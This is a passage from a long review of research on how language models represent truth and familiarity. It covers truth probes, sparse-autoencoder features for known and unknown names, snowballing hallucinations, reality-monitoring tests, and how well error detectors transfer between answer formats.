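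| Oslo is not in Peru | true | (1, −3) | −10 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 3) | 10 | −2 |
| Oslo is not in Norway | false | (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 |

The old direction, (2, 4), gets all four wrong. Across all eight statements, the true ones have a mean of (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). Their difference gives the direction (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. The plain statements already contained the shared signal, but the recipe gave more weight to a stronger signal that did not generalise.

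Real hidden states look similar. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that does not reverse. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the direction that does not reverse was dominant by the middle layers.

Ying and colleagues found a shared direction in the same way. A single probe fitted on all their datasets worked well on each one, including the sycophantic and reversed lies that the other probes had failed on. When they removed the shared directions from the hidden states and fitted new probes, each new probe worked on the kind of statement it was fitted on but was near chance on the rest. They conclude that models have truth directions ranging from general to highly specific.

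But a probe can work across every subject even if the model has no single representation of truth. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. History statements produce (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while chemistry statements produce (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) scores every true statement +1 and every false one −1, even though the two subjects have no truth direction in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of this kind. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, its preference for correct answers over wrong ones rose slightly on average, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

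The angle between two directions can mislead too. Ordinary cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites, and it treats all the numbers in a hidden state as equally important. In Llama 3.3 70B, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lies along fewer than 100 directions. They therefore weighted the comparison by how much the data vary:

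similarity = (a · Σb) / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)],

where a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the test data vary together. This weighted similarity, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −99/101, or −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the two inputs vary independently, with a variance of 100 for the first and only 0.01 for the second, the weighted similarity is 99/101, or +0.98. The probes give almost identical scores because the input for which they have weights of opposite sign barely changes.

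Across Ying and colleagues' pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. Developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of text, because computing it requires a second probe fitted on labelled examples of that text. But the result does show that directions "nearly at right angles" may still transfer well. In the first version of Armstrong and colleagues' study, the science and biology directions in a small Qwen model had an ordinary cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet using the science direction to choose answers to biology questions was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ranking the answers by the probability of their text.

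A signal that transfers widely may still not indicate whether a statement is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. When a model hallucinates by drawing on real associations with the subject, its hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors fail. Hallucinations without such associations form a distinct cluster that is easier to detect. If so, a detector might catch an invented birthplace for Odalys Ferrenbach, about whom the model has learned nothing, but miss an answer about the 1968 Oscars that names a famous but wrong actor.

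## Does false familiarity lead a model to fabricate?

A model processes the name in a question before it chooses an option or writes an answer. If it registers at that point whether the name is familiar, mistaking an unfamiliar name for a familiar one could cause errors in both formats. The model might accept a false statement about Odalys Ferrenbach or invent a biography of her.

Researchers can make models invent facts by changing internal features that respond to known and unknown names. It is less clear how much these features matter when nobody changes them. False familiarity can't explain every confabulation, because models also invent facts about names they don't recognise.

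### Features for known and unknown names

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite it as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, its activation a is the amount of that direction in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Training penalises activations above zero, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Researchers call each entry in the list a feature and work out what it represents from the texts that activate it. They can also raise a feature's activation by steering along its direction.

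Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They had it complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they then looked at the last token of the name and computed

separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

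Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. The researchers wanted features that worked for all four kinds of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four and chose the top ones. A feature that scored 0.6 on every kind would beat one that scored 0.9 on three kinds and 0.2 on songs.

The top-ranked "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" one on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Neither feature seems to measure only how predictable the words are, since the correlation between activation and token probability was below 0.07.

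The "known" features were sometimes active for songs released after the models' training data ended. Across 283 such songs, they were active for 6% of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in the larger Gemma 2 9B. This looks like false recognition, although some titles may have appeared in the training data in another context. The figures cover only activations, so they don't show whether the models invented facts about those songs.

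The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer after the researchers raised the "known" feature. Across 100 questions about unknown names, however, raising the feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" feature had a much larger effect. Raising it made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Removing its direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Removing a signal of unfamiliarity therefore seems to be an easier way to make a model answer than adding a signal of familiarity. But in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering suppressed abstention as easily as it induced it, so this may not hold for other models.

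### The same features at normal strength

Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the hidden states, and such a large push can have odd effects. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to it. A moderate push along the "unknown" direction produced a refusal, but a stronger one made the model describe him as a professional soccer player.

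Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same two features at values that occur naturally. They matched questions about known and unknown names, then copied the feature's value from the unknown name into the run with the known name. They call this installation, and measure its effect as

ρ = (abstention after installation − abstention on known names) / (abstention on unknown names − abstention on known names).

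Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known names and 70% of questions about unknown ones. If installing the feature raises abstention on known names to 13%, ρ is 3/60, or 0.05, which means the feature accounts for 5% of the natural difference.

Che and Li found that setting either feature to its natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. Abstention rose strongly only when they pushed the "unknown" feature beyond its normal range. Their method can detect effects at natural values, as it did for a separate refusal direction.

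They also asked Gemma about the same things by their common names and by rare aliases. Gemma answered more accurately with the common names. Copying the "known" feature's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt did not recover that gain, so the feature does not supply the missing facts.

A model may still use familiarity in a form that no single feature captures. Che and Li computed another direction by subtracting the average hidden state for unknown names from that for known ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing natural values along this direction affected abstention strongly, but removing them affected it only weakly. The direction was therefore enough to change the behaviour, but the model could abstain without it. In Gemma, removing the values had the stronger effect and installing them had a weak one, which suggests that abstention there depends on this direction together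 with something else.

### A default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what determines whether a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers a question. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of it from 30 million interpretable features, traced how the features in the copy influenced one another, and checked the results by changing features in the real model.

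They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise, and compared the result with the same question about Michael Jordan. The traces suggest four steps:

1. A question from a user activates "can't answer" features by default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the refusal.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both of these groups.
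4. With the refusal suppressed, other features determine what the model writes, such as "basketball" for Jordan.

In the Michael Batkin example, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, but the refusal was stronger. When the researchers strengthened the "known" features, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Familiarity thus removed the refusal without supplying a fact. The model also invented an answer without this intervention when the researchers gave it plain text to continue instead of a chat question, completing "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

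The circuit can also fail without intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. Without any suppression, it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, for whom the features were inactive.

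The model had learned about Karpathy, so his name was familiar and the error is not quite false recognition. The mistake was to treat that familiarity as a sign that the model could also name one of his papers.

These are selected cases from one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to intervene strongly relative to the features' normal activations. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, which fits the weak effects at natural values in Gemma.

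### Models that rarely refuse

False familiarity can cause fabrication only by suppressing a refusal that the model would otherwise give. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compares how models respond to requests for biographies. One group of models often refuses, while another always produces a confident-looking life story. A model in the second group can invent a career for Odalys Ferrenbach without any false familiarity.

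Some models refuse for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. In Kazei's test, all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. The model never refused the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder for a feature specific to confabulation in this model and found none. He interprets confabulation as the ordinary process of answering, but with the fact missing.

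Training can also weaken refusals. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), models refused fewer questions about unknown people and invented more answers as the misleading correlations in the experiment became stronger. For example, a model might learn to guess a person's background from the form of their name. It could then give a plausible answer about an unknown person without falsely recognizing them.

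Even a small model can recognise names. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a probe almost perfectly separated famous names from invented ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The signal carried over between athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Factual knowledge depended much more on model size. A small model may therefore recognise many names without being able to recall much about them. Claude 3.5 Haiku was in this situation when it made its error about Karpathy. But famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so the result is weak evidence about names a model only half knows.

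### Signals before an open answer

Ardoin and colleagues looked for a confabulation signal using ordinary requests, without answer options or a scripted start to the reply. Their 1,510 prompts covered English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture, with both real and invented examples in each category. The researchers recorded Llama 3 8B's hidden states at the end of each prompt, before it began to answer.

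A classifier trained on seven of the subjects distinguished real from invented things in the eighth with 92.5–100% accuracy. The results were more consistent than with training on medical questions alone, which led to failures. However, the labels record whether the thing in the question was real, not whether the model's answer was correct. A prompt about an invented film was labeled "invented" even if the model correctly replied that the film did not exist.

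The classifier might therefore have detected only whether a name was known. To test this, Ardoin and colleagues trained it on the same celebrity names with different questions, then measured its accuracy on the other subjects, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Question about the celebrity used in training | Accuracy on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Give a short biography | 94.2% |
| Give the date of birth | 93.9% |
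| Write the name in reverse | 71.2% |
| What is the last letter of the name? | 50.3% |
| Does the name rhyme with "Morning"? | 47.8% |

The signal transferred well only when the question required knowledge of the person. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how the model responds to a factual question, not simply whether it knows the name.

This is compatible with an earlier familiarity check. The features in Gemma appear at the name, while these recordings come from the end of the prompt. A model could detect that a name is unfamiliar and pass that information on only when the prompt requires facts about the person. If so, a true/false question about a birthplace should produce the signal too, because it also requires such facts. The medical prompts include some yes/no questions, such as whether Sjögren's syndrome is related to arthritis, but the accuracy figures pool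 them with open ones.

### Errors that look like recall

Even a perfect familiarity check would miss many errors about famous people. Cheang and colleagues separated two kinds of error by testing how much each answer depended on the name in the prompt. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 facts, then blocked attention to the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise.

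For example, a model may associate Barack Obama with Chicago so strongly that it gives Chicago as his birthplace. It has no such association for an obscure name like Brenda Johnston, and instead gives a plausible city such as Portland.

| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number among Llama 3 8B's answers | 7,381 | 1,406 |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 94% | 1% |
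| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 34% | 14% |
| AUROC of probes on internal states | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Refusals after training on that kind of error | 82% | 33% |

The probes easily separated unassociated errors from correct answers, but they did only slightly better than chance on associated errors. In Mistral 7B, the AUROCs, which measure this separation, were 0.81–0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.57–0.63 for associated ones.

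Training the model to refuse had similar limits. After training on unassociated errors, Llama 3 8B refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of errors of that kind. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the hidden states of associated errors and correct answers.

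Some of this overlap follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors, as wrong answers that depend on the name as much as correct answers do. A probe that measured only that dependence could not distinguish these errors from correct answers. But if the hidden states also contained a strong signal of truth, a probe should still have found it. The low AUROCs are therefore evidence against such a signal, at least in the short completions the researchers tested.

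False familiarity probably doesn't explain either kind of error. Unassociated errors mostly involve obscure names, while associated errors mostly involve names that the model has good reason to treat as familiar. Associated errors made up 29% of errors in the most popular group, compared with about 1% in the least popular group. A detector based on familiarity would miss many associated errors and might flag correct answers about obscure people.

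### Agreeing about things that do not exist

Models can also favour the same invented answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. The model that wrote each question marked one of its four options as correct. The researchers then shuffled the options and asked all 13 models each question.

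The answers matched the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For half of the questions, the first model had written a textbook-style paragraph about its concept before writing the question. Agreement on these questions rose to 86%, even though the answering models did not see the paragraph. After the usual test correction for guessing, the two rates are 39% and 81%.

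The options contain clues, which could explain this without a shared false memory. In the questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. The researchers tried 340 questions themselves and did much worse than the models, so the models evidently used subtler clues as well.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the options and calculated how probable each one was as a free-text reply. The marked option was the most probable reply in only 32–34% of direct questions for four open models, and in 49–56% of paragraph-based questions for the three smaller ones. Much of the agreement thus depended on seeing the options together. This comparison uses the same items with and without a list, but the models scored existing replies rather than writing their own.

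The models also had some ability to identify the concepts as fictional, often answering no when asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept. In the multiple-choice test, they were less likely to choose an added fifth option stating that the concept did not exist. Zhou and colleagues infer that models often fail to use this ability when they answer a question. However, the models had more information in the direct test, which included the whole paragraph, than in the multiple-choice test, which included only the question and its options.

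### How far the human comparison goes

The closest human parallel to the Karpathy error is the false fame of Sebastian Weisdorf, whose name students judged famous because it was familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question. The students could correct for familiarity if they remembered seeing the name on the list. A model would need a similar check on whether it can recall the particular fact, and any such check failed in this case.

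Associated errors are more like the false memories of "sleep" in the DRM experiments than the shared answers to imaginary questions are. In both associated errors and DRM false memories, a strong association produces a wrong answer that closely resembles a correct memory. The shared answers are a weaker parallel because DRM participants have studied a list of words related to "sleep", while the models may just be good at spotting the option that a question-writer would mark as correct.

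In the false fame experiments, the familiarity came from reading a name, whereas most of the evidence from models comes from artificially strong changes to hidden states. Copying natural values, as Che and Li did, is closer to the human experiment, but it had little effect for the published features. The experiments also measured different outcomes. The students only judged whether a name was famous and were not asked to describe Weisdorf's career.

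A direct test in models would track the same familiarity feature, for the same names, in both a recognition task and open-ended generation. Ferrando and colleagues came close. Besides open questions, they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, allowing only "yes" or "no". The model favoured "yes" for unknown names even without steering. Raising the "known" feature pushed it slightly further towards "yes", while raising the "unknown" feature for known names pushed it towards "no".

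The same features can therefore influence both a model's yes/no answer about a name and whether it answers an open question. But these are average effects of steering, and they don't show that a model invents facts about the particular names it wrongly labels as known. The yes/no question also covers only the name, so a model could correctly answer "yes" for Karpathy and still accept a false statement about which papers he wrote.

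Recording the feature in both formats would not show whether it contributes to both errors. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that are identical up to the end of the name have identical hidden states at the name. The feature would have the same value there whether the prompt went on to ask for a birthplace or to propose Ghent. Researchers would have to change that value within its natural range and see whether the model became more likely both to accept Ghent and to invent a birthplace when asked for one.

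## Can a model tell what it learned from what it made up?

In free text, one error can lead to another because each word depends on the text before it. If a model writing a biography of Odalys Ferrenbach wrongly says that she was born in Ghent, it may go on to write that she studied at a conservatory there. This can't happen in a multiple-choice question where the model outputs one letter and only the tester's words come before it, so a detector fitted to such answers has no examples of these errors in its training data.

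A model could break the chain if it could tell that it had made Ghent up. Psychologists call this ability "reality monitoring" in humans. It is the part of source monitoring that separates what people perceived from what they imagined.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered that it does not.

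| Question | GPT-4's wrong answers, out of 500 | Share whose false justification GPT-4 later rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 374 | 92.5% |
| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | 435 | 74.3% |
| Do these flights connect two cities? | 442 | 94.3% |

GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false justifications on average, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. So a model can write a claim in free text that it would reject in a recognition task. But Zhang and colleagues checked only false claims, so a model that always replied "no" would have scored 100%. Only the senator questions tested stored facts, and GPT-4's rejection rate was lowest on those questions.

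Many of the errors came from answering too early. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4%. Reasoning first can help with questions about prime numbers, but not with questions that have no answer, such as where a composer who never existed was born.

Models may also be less critical of text that appears to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors, either as their own output or as outside text, and most models corrected the outside version more readily. The benchmark's measure of this gap, the "blind spot", averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after an error led to more corrections, so the models had some ability to correct themselves that they rarely used.

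### Inventions in longer texts

More recent studies disagree about how much one made-up claim raises the risk of others later in the text. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, claims were 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size to 1.71 at 8 billion parameters, where the risk was about 29% after a supported claim and about 50% after an unsupported one.

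Neighbouring claims may simply be equally hard. For example, a composer's childhood may be more obscure than her career. The pattern also held within responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so differences between topics can't explain it, though differences between parts of one biography still could.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect more directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies, then falsified the first sentence of each and let the model continue from there.

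| Opening sentence | Correct facts in first sentence | Correct facts in second sentence | Correct facts in all later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening barely affected what followed, but this was a mild test. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which they moved Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, and few later facts about an actor depend on that. A false birthplace or profession might affect the later text more.

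Zhao and colleagues also measured how errors cluster in ordinary biographies. The correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was about 0.1, and there was no reliable link between facts further apart. Chakrabarti's figures for the 8-billion-parameter model imply a correlation of about 0.2 between neighbours. Both results suggest that any effect of one error on later facts is short-lived. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it learned well.

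Detectors can still have trouble with follow-on inventions, the ones that come after the first in a run. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Follow-on inventions scored 28–34% lower than first ones, so the method was less likely to flag them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they were also more than twice as common as first inventions. The model's uncertainty about its next token jumped when an invention began but halved within one token. Semantic entropy is calculated from the model's outputs. A probe on hidden states might do better, or it might fail in the same way.

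Errors may spread further when a model acts on what it has written. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced possible links between errors in systems that search the web and write reports. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that appeared to lead to others occurred early in the work.

### Giving multiple choice a history

Researchers can separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of answer format by adding a conversation history to a recognition task. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open models difficult multiple-choice science questions. Before each question, they inserted turns in which the model appeared to have already given a particular wrong answer.

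A model that picked among the three wrong options at random would match the inserted option a third of the time. After two such turns, 45–87% of the models' wrong choices matched it, and after ten turns 75–99% did. Answers also became more uniform, and after ten turns Gemma 2 9B gave the same option in all 50 attempts at each question. A detector that relies on variation between answers would miss these errors.

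An earlier error can therefore affect a choice among options as well as free text. But the inserted options were random, and ten repetitions of one mistake are unusual in real conversations. Nam and colleagues also tested three larger commercial models on geometry problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared to be the model's own and 39% when the user suggested it, so the apparent source made little difference.

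*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of errors in a model's history on a long task and measured accuracy at the same later step. More past errors lowered accuracy, even in larger models. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when models could reason before answering. But that task involved looking up values and adding them, so it isn't clear whether reasoning would also stop an invented birthplace from leading to an invented conservatory.

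False information in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, added misleading passages to questions that three open models usually answered correctly. On the questions where the models then gave mostly wrong answers, their measured uncertainty was lower than it had been for their earlier correct answers. But the prompt restricted the models to the supplied sources, so they may have been following instructions. In that case, the low uncertainty could be about what the passage said rather than what was true.

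### Who supplied the word?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human memory test for six open models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3. The test used pairs of related words from DRM lists. On each trial, the model either saw both words and had to copy the second, or saw only the first and had to supply a second. It then had to state whether it had been given the second word or had produced it itself, and how confident it was.

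When this question came immediately afterwards, all six models were right about every word they had supplied. This success is trivial because the incomplete pair and the model's own word were still in the context, so the model could look up the answer without remembering anything.

The models made more mistakes about words they had read. Llama 3.3 was right about 94% of these words when it did the whole task in one reply, and all of them when the steps were split into separate turns. With separate turns, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was right about only 48%.

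Some of these errors began with bad copying. When Gemma did everything in one reply, it failed to reproduce the given word on 63% of trials. If it wrote a different word, "from myself" is arguably the right answer. When it copied the word correctly, it always named the correct source. With separate turns, it copied much more accurately but named the correct source for only 54% of the words it copied correctly, so bad copying can't explain those mistakes.

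In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the words they had read but only 38% of the words they had supplied. This gap mostly reflects a tendency to answer "from outside", which they also did for 62% of their own words, rather than better memory for what they had read. Most models had a d′ near zero, so they could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

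Across the models, confidence was unrelated to whether a judgement about the source was right. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 after each answer whether it had been correct, its d′ after 10 pairs rose to 2.3. But with this feedback, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.34 for picking out its correct judgements, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the model could not see the whole conversation, rather than because it failed to use it. Ranjan and colleagues kept the software's default limit on context length, so the model could no longer see the earliest pairs in any conversation that exceeded it.

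### Disowning an inserted word

A model might also check whether a word matches what it was about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this in Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced it to answer with a random word, such as "bread". They then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident, and Claude usually called it an accident.

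The researchers then repeated the exchange, but added a direction representing "bread" to the model's hidden states for the original sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. The test covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, they added the direction for an unrelated word. Adding the matching direction after the forced answer did not have a similar effect.

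The timing suggests that Claude compares the word with its own earlier internal activity rather than judging from the text alone. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

This check would not catch most confabulations. A random word inserted into a model's answer doesn't match its earlier activity, but if the model writes "Ghent" without interference, its earlier activity should match that word. The model could correctly report that it meant to write "Ghent" even if it had made up the birthplace.

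### When a model learns its own inventions

Training can also make a model's inventions persist beyond a single conversation. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning before it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after placing it in Arizona.

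They trained six open models on questions about stories and on trivia. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained an invented fact, even when the final answer was right. The researchers turned such inventions into multiple-choice questions, with the invention as one of four options, and tested the models at several points in training. They computed

memorisation score = (average share of inventions chosen after training on them) − (share chosen just before).

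For example, Qwen3-8B chose 41.2% of its trivia inventions before training on them and 44.9% afterwards, a score of 3.7 points. The average score across all six models and both sets of questions was 4.83 points. The average was 0.17 points for inventions on questions left out of the training.

How strongly a model memorises an invention seems to depend more on reward than on having written it. When the final answer was wrong, the score was generally near zero or negative. On trivia questions, the models memorised inventions they had retracted about as strongly as those they had let stand.

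A multiple-choice question can exaggerate what a model has learned. In a sample of 200 trivia items, only 39 included the true answer, so the models often had to choose among false options. When "None of the above" was available, they chose it an average of 7.23 percentage points less often after training on an invention. This makes it less likely that they were only picking the least bad option, but they were still choosing from a list.

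Atmakuru and Goyal warn that choosing an invention does not imply that a model would write it. They therefore also calculated how probable each invention was as a reply when the model saw no options:

log P(invention | question) = log P(first token | question) + log P(second token | question and first token) + …

This log-probability rose sharply after training on an invention and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for inventions from the untrained questions. Training therefore also makes the model more likely to produce the invention, so the effect does not depend on the wording of the other options or the choice of a letter.

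A rise in log-probability doesn't show how often the model would write the invention. If the invention's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, its natural log increases by about 2.3, but the model will still almost never write it. Together, the two measures show that the same training makes the model favor an invention more in both formats, but they don't show whether the same internal signal is present in both.

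### Where the human comparison fails

People have to infer a memory's source from clues in its content. Within a conversation, a model has the exact words, with markers showing whose turn each belongs to, so it doesn't have to reconstruct what was said or who said it. It can still misuse this record, as the word-pair experiments show.

The models' errors also differ from people's. Related words mislead people in DRM experiments, but relatedness had almost no effect on the models' judgements about the source and slightly improved their copying.

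Facts stored in a model's weights may have neither kind of clue. Training on an encyclopedia and training on a model's own reasoning adjust the same weights, and neither necessarily leaves a separate record of the source. A model can learn a fact's source if the text names it, and less obvious traces may remain. But the retracted inventions show that a model can learn a claim without learning the correction that followed it.

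If a model made up the claim that Ferrenbach was born in Ghent and training rewarded the answer containing it, the claim might become a learned misconception, which the model would later produce much as it produces a fact from an encyclopedia.

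## Do detectors trained in one answer format work in another?

A probe trained on multiple-choice questions can catch invented claims in biographies only if the same internal pattern accompanies both kinds of error. Researchers have tested several similar cases, with mixed results. Probes trained on true and false statements detect some errors in short free answers, and probes trained on short answers detect many of the errors in long texts. But a probe that reads hidden states directly and was trained on a mix of multiple-choice, yes/no and short-answer questions does little better than guessing on biographies.

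### How much of a detector's skill survives

An AUROC of 0.65 in a new format is hard to interpret by itself. The detector may have lost most of its skill, or the errors there may be hard for any detector to find. A second detector, trained in the target setting, provides the missing comparison:

retention = (transfer AUROC − 0.5) / (AUROC of a detector trained in the target setting − 0.5).

Suppose a probe trained on biographies has an AUROC of 0.90 on new biographies, and a probe trained on multiple choice has 0.70 on the same biographies. Guessing gives 0.5, so the multiple-choice probe has half the biography probe's advantage over guessing, and retention is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. A retention of 1 means no loss, 0 means the detector does no better than guessing, and a negative value means it usually ranks errors below correct answers. Retention can exceed 1 if the detector trained in the target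 setting had too little data or poor labels, and it becomes unreliable when that detector's AUROC is close to 0.5. Like AUROC, retention doesn't show whether an error threshold set in the old format still works in the new one.

Some kinds of error are much easier to detect than others, even for detectors trained on them. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. It fitted the trainable detectors separately on each dataset, so its results don't measure transfer, but they provide scores for the formula's denominator. The table gives the AUROC of SAPLMA, a small neural network that classifies hidden states.

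| Model | CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | TriviaQA (short answers) | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.764 | 0.854 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.866 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.705 | 0.827 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.721 | 0.917 | 0.666 |

A transferred detector that scored 0.65 would do no worse than SAPLMA on Qwen3-8B's summaries but much worse on trivia.

Lucky guesses may explain part of the gap in detector performance between multiple choice and short answers. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses among four options on the other 40. It gets 70 right, ten of them by luck, and 30 wrong. An ideal detector would flag every guess and nothing else. Of the 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, it would order 1,800 correctly and tie on the 300 that involve a lucky guess. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 1,950/2,100, or 0.93. On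 a true/false test with the same score of 70%, the model would know only 40 answers and guess 30 more correctly, and the detector's AUROC would fall to 0.79. Guesses at short answers are rarely right, so the same detector's AUROC would be close to 1 there.

Lucky guesses are also labeled as correct in multiple-choice training data, so a probe trained on that data may be poor at detecting free-text errors even if the model's internal activity is the same in both formats. However, the datasets in the table also cover different subjects, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

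### From statements to short answers

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe only on statements that researchers had labelled true or false. The statements covered six topics, including cities, chemical symbols, inventors and Spanish translations, in both plain and negated form. Each probe learned to classify a statement as true or false from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the last token.

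Bao and colleagues then tested the probes, without refitting them, on MMLU and TriviaQA. For MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, they paired each question with its correct answer and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, they had the model write 20 answers to each question. All four types of probe did better than chance on both.

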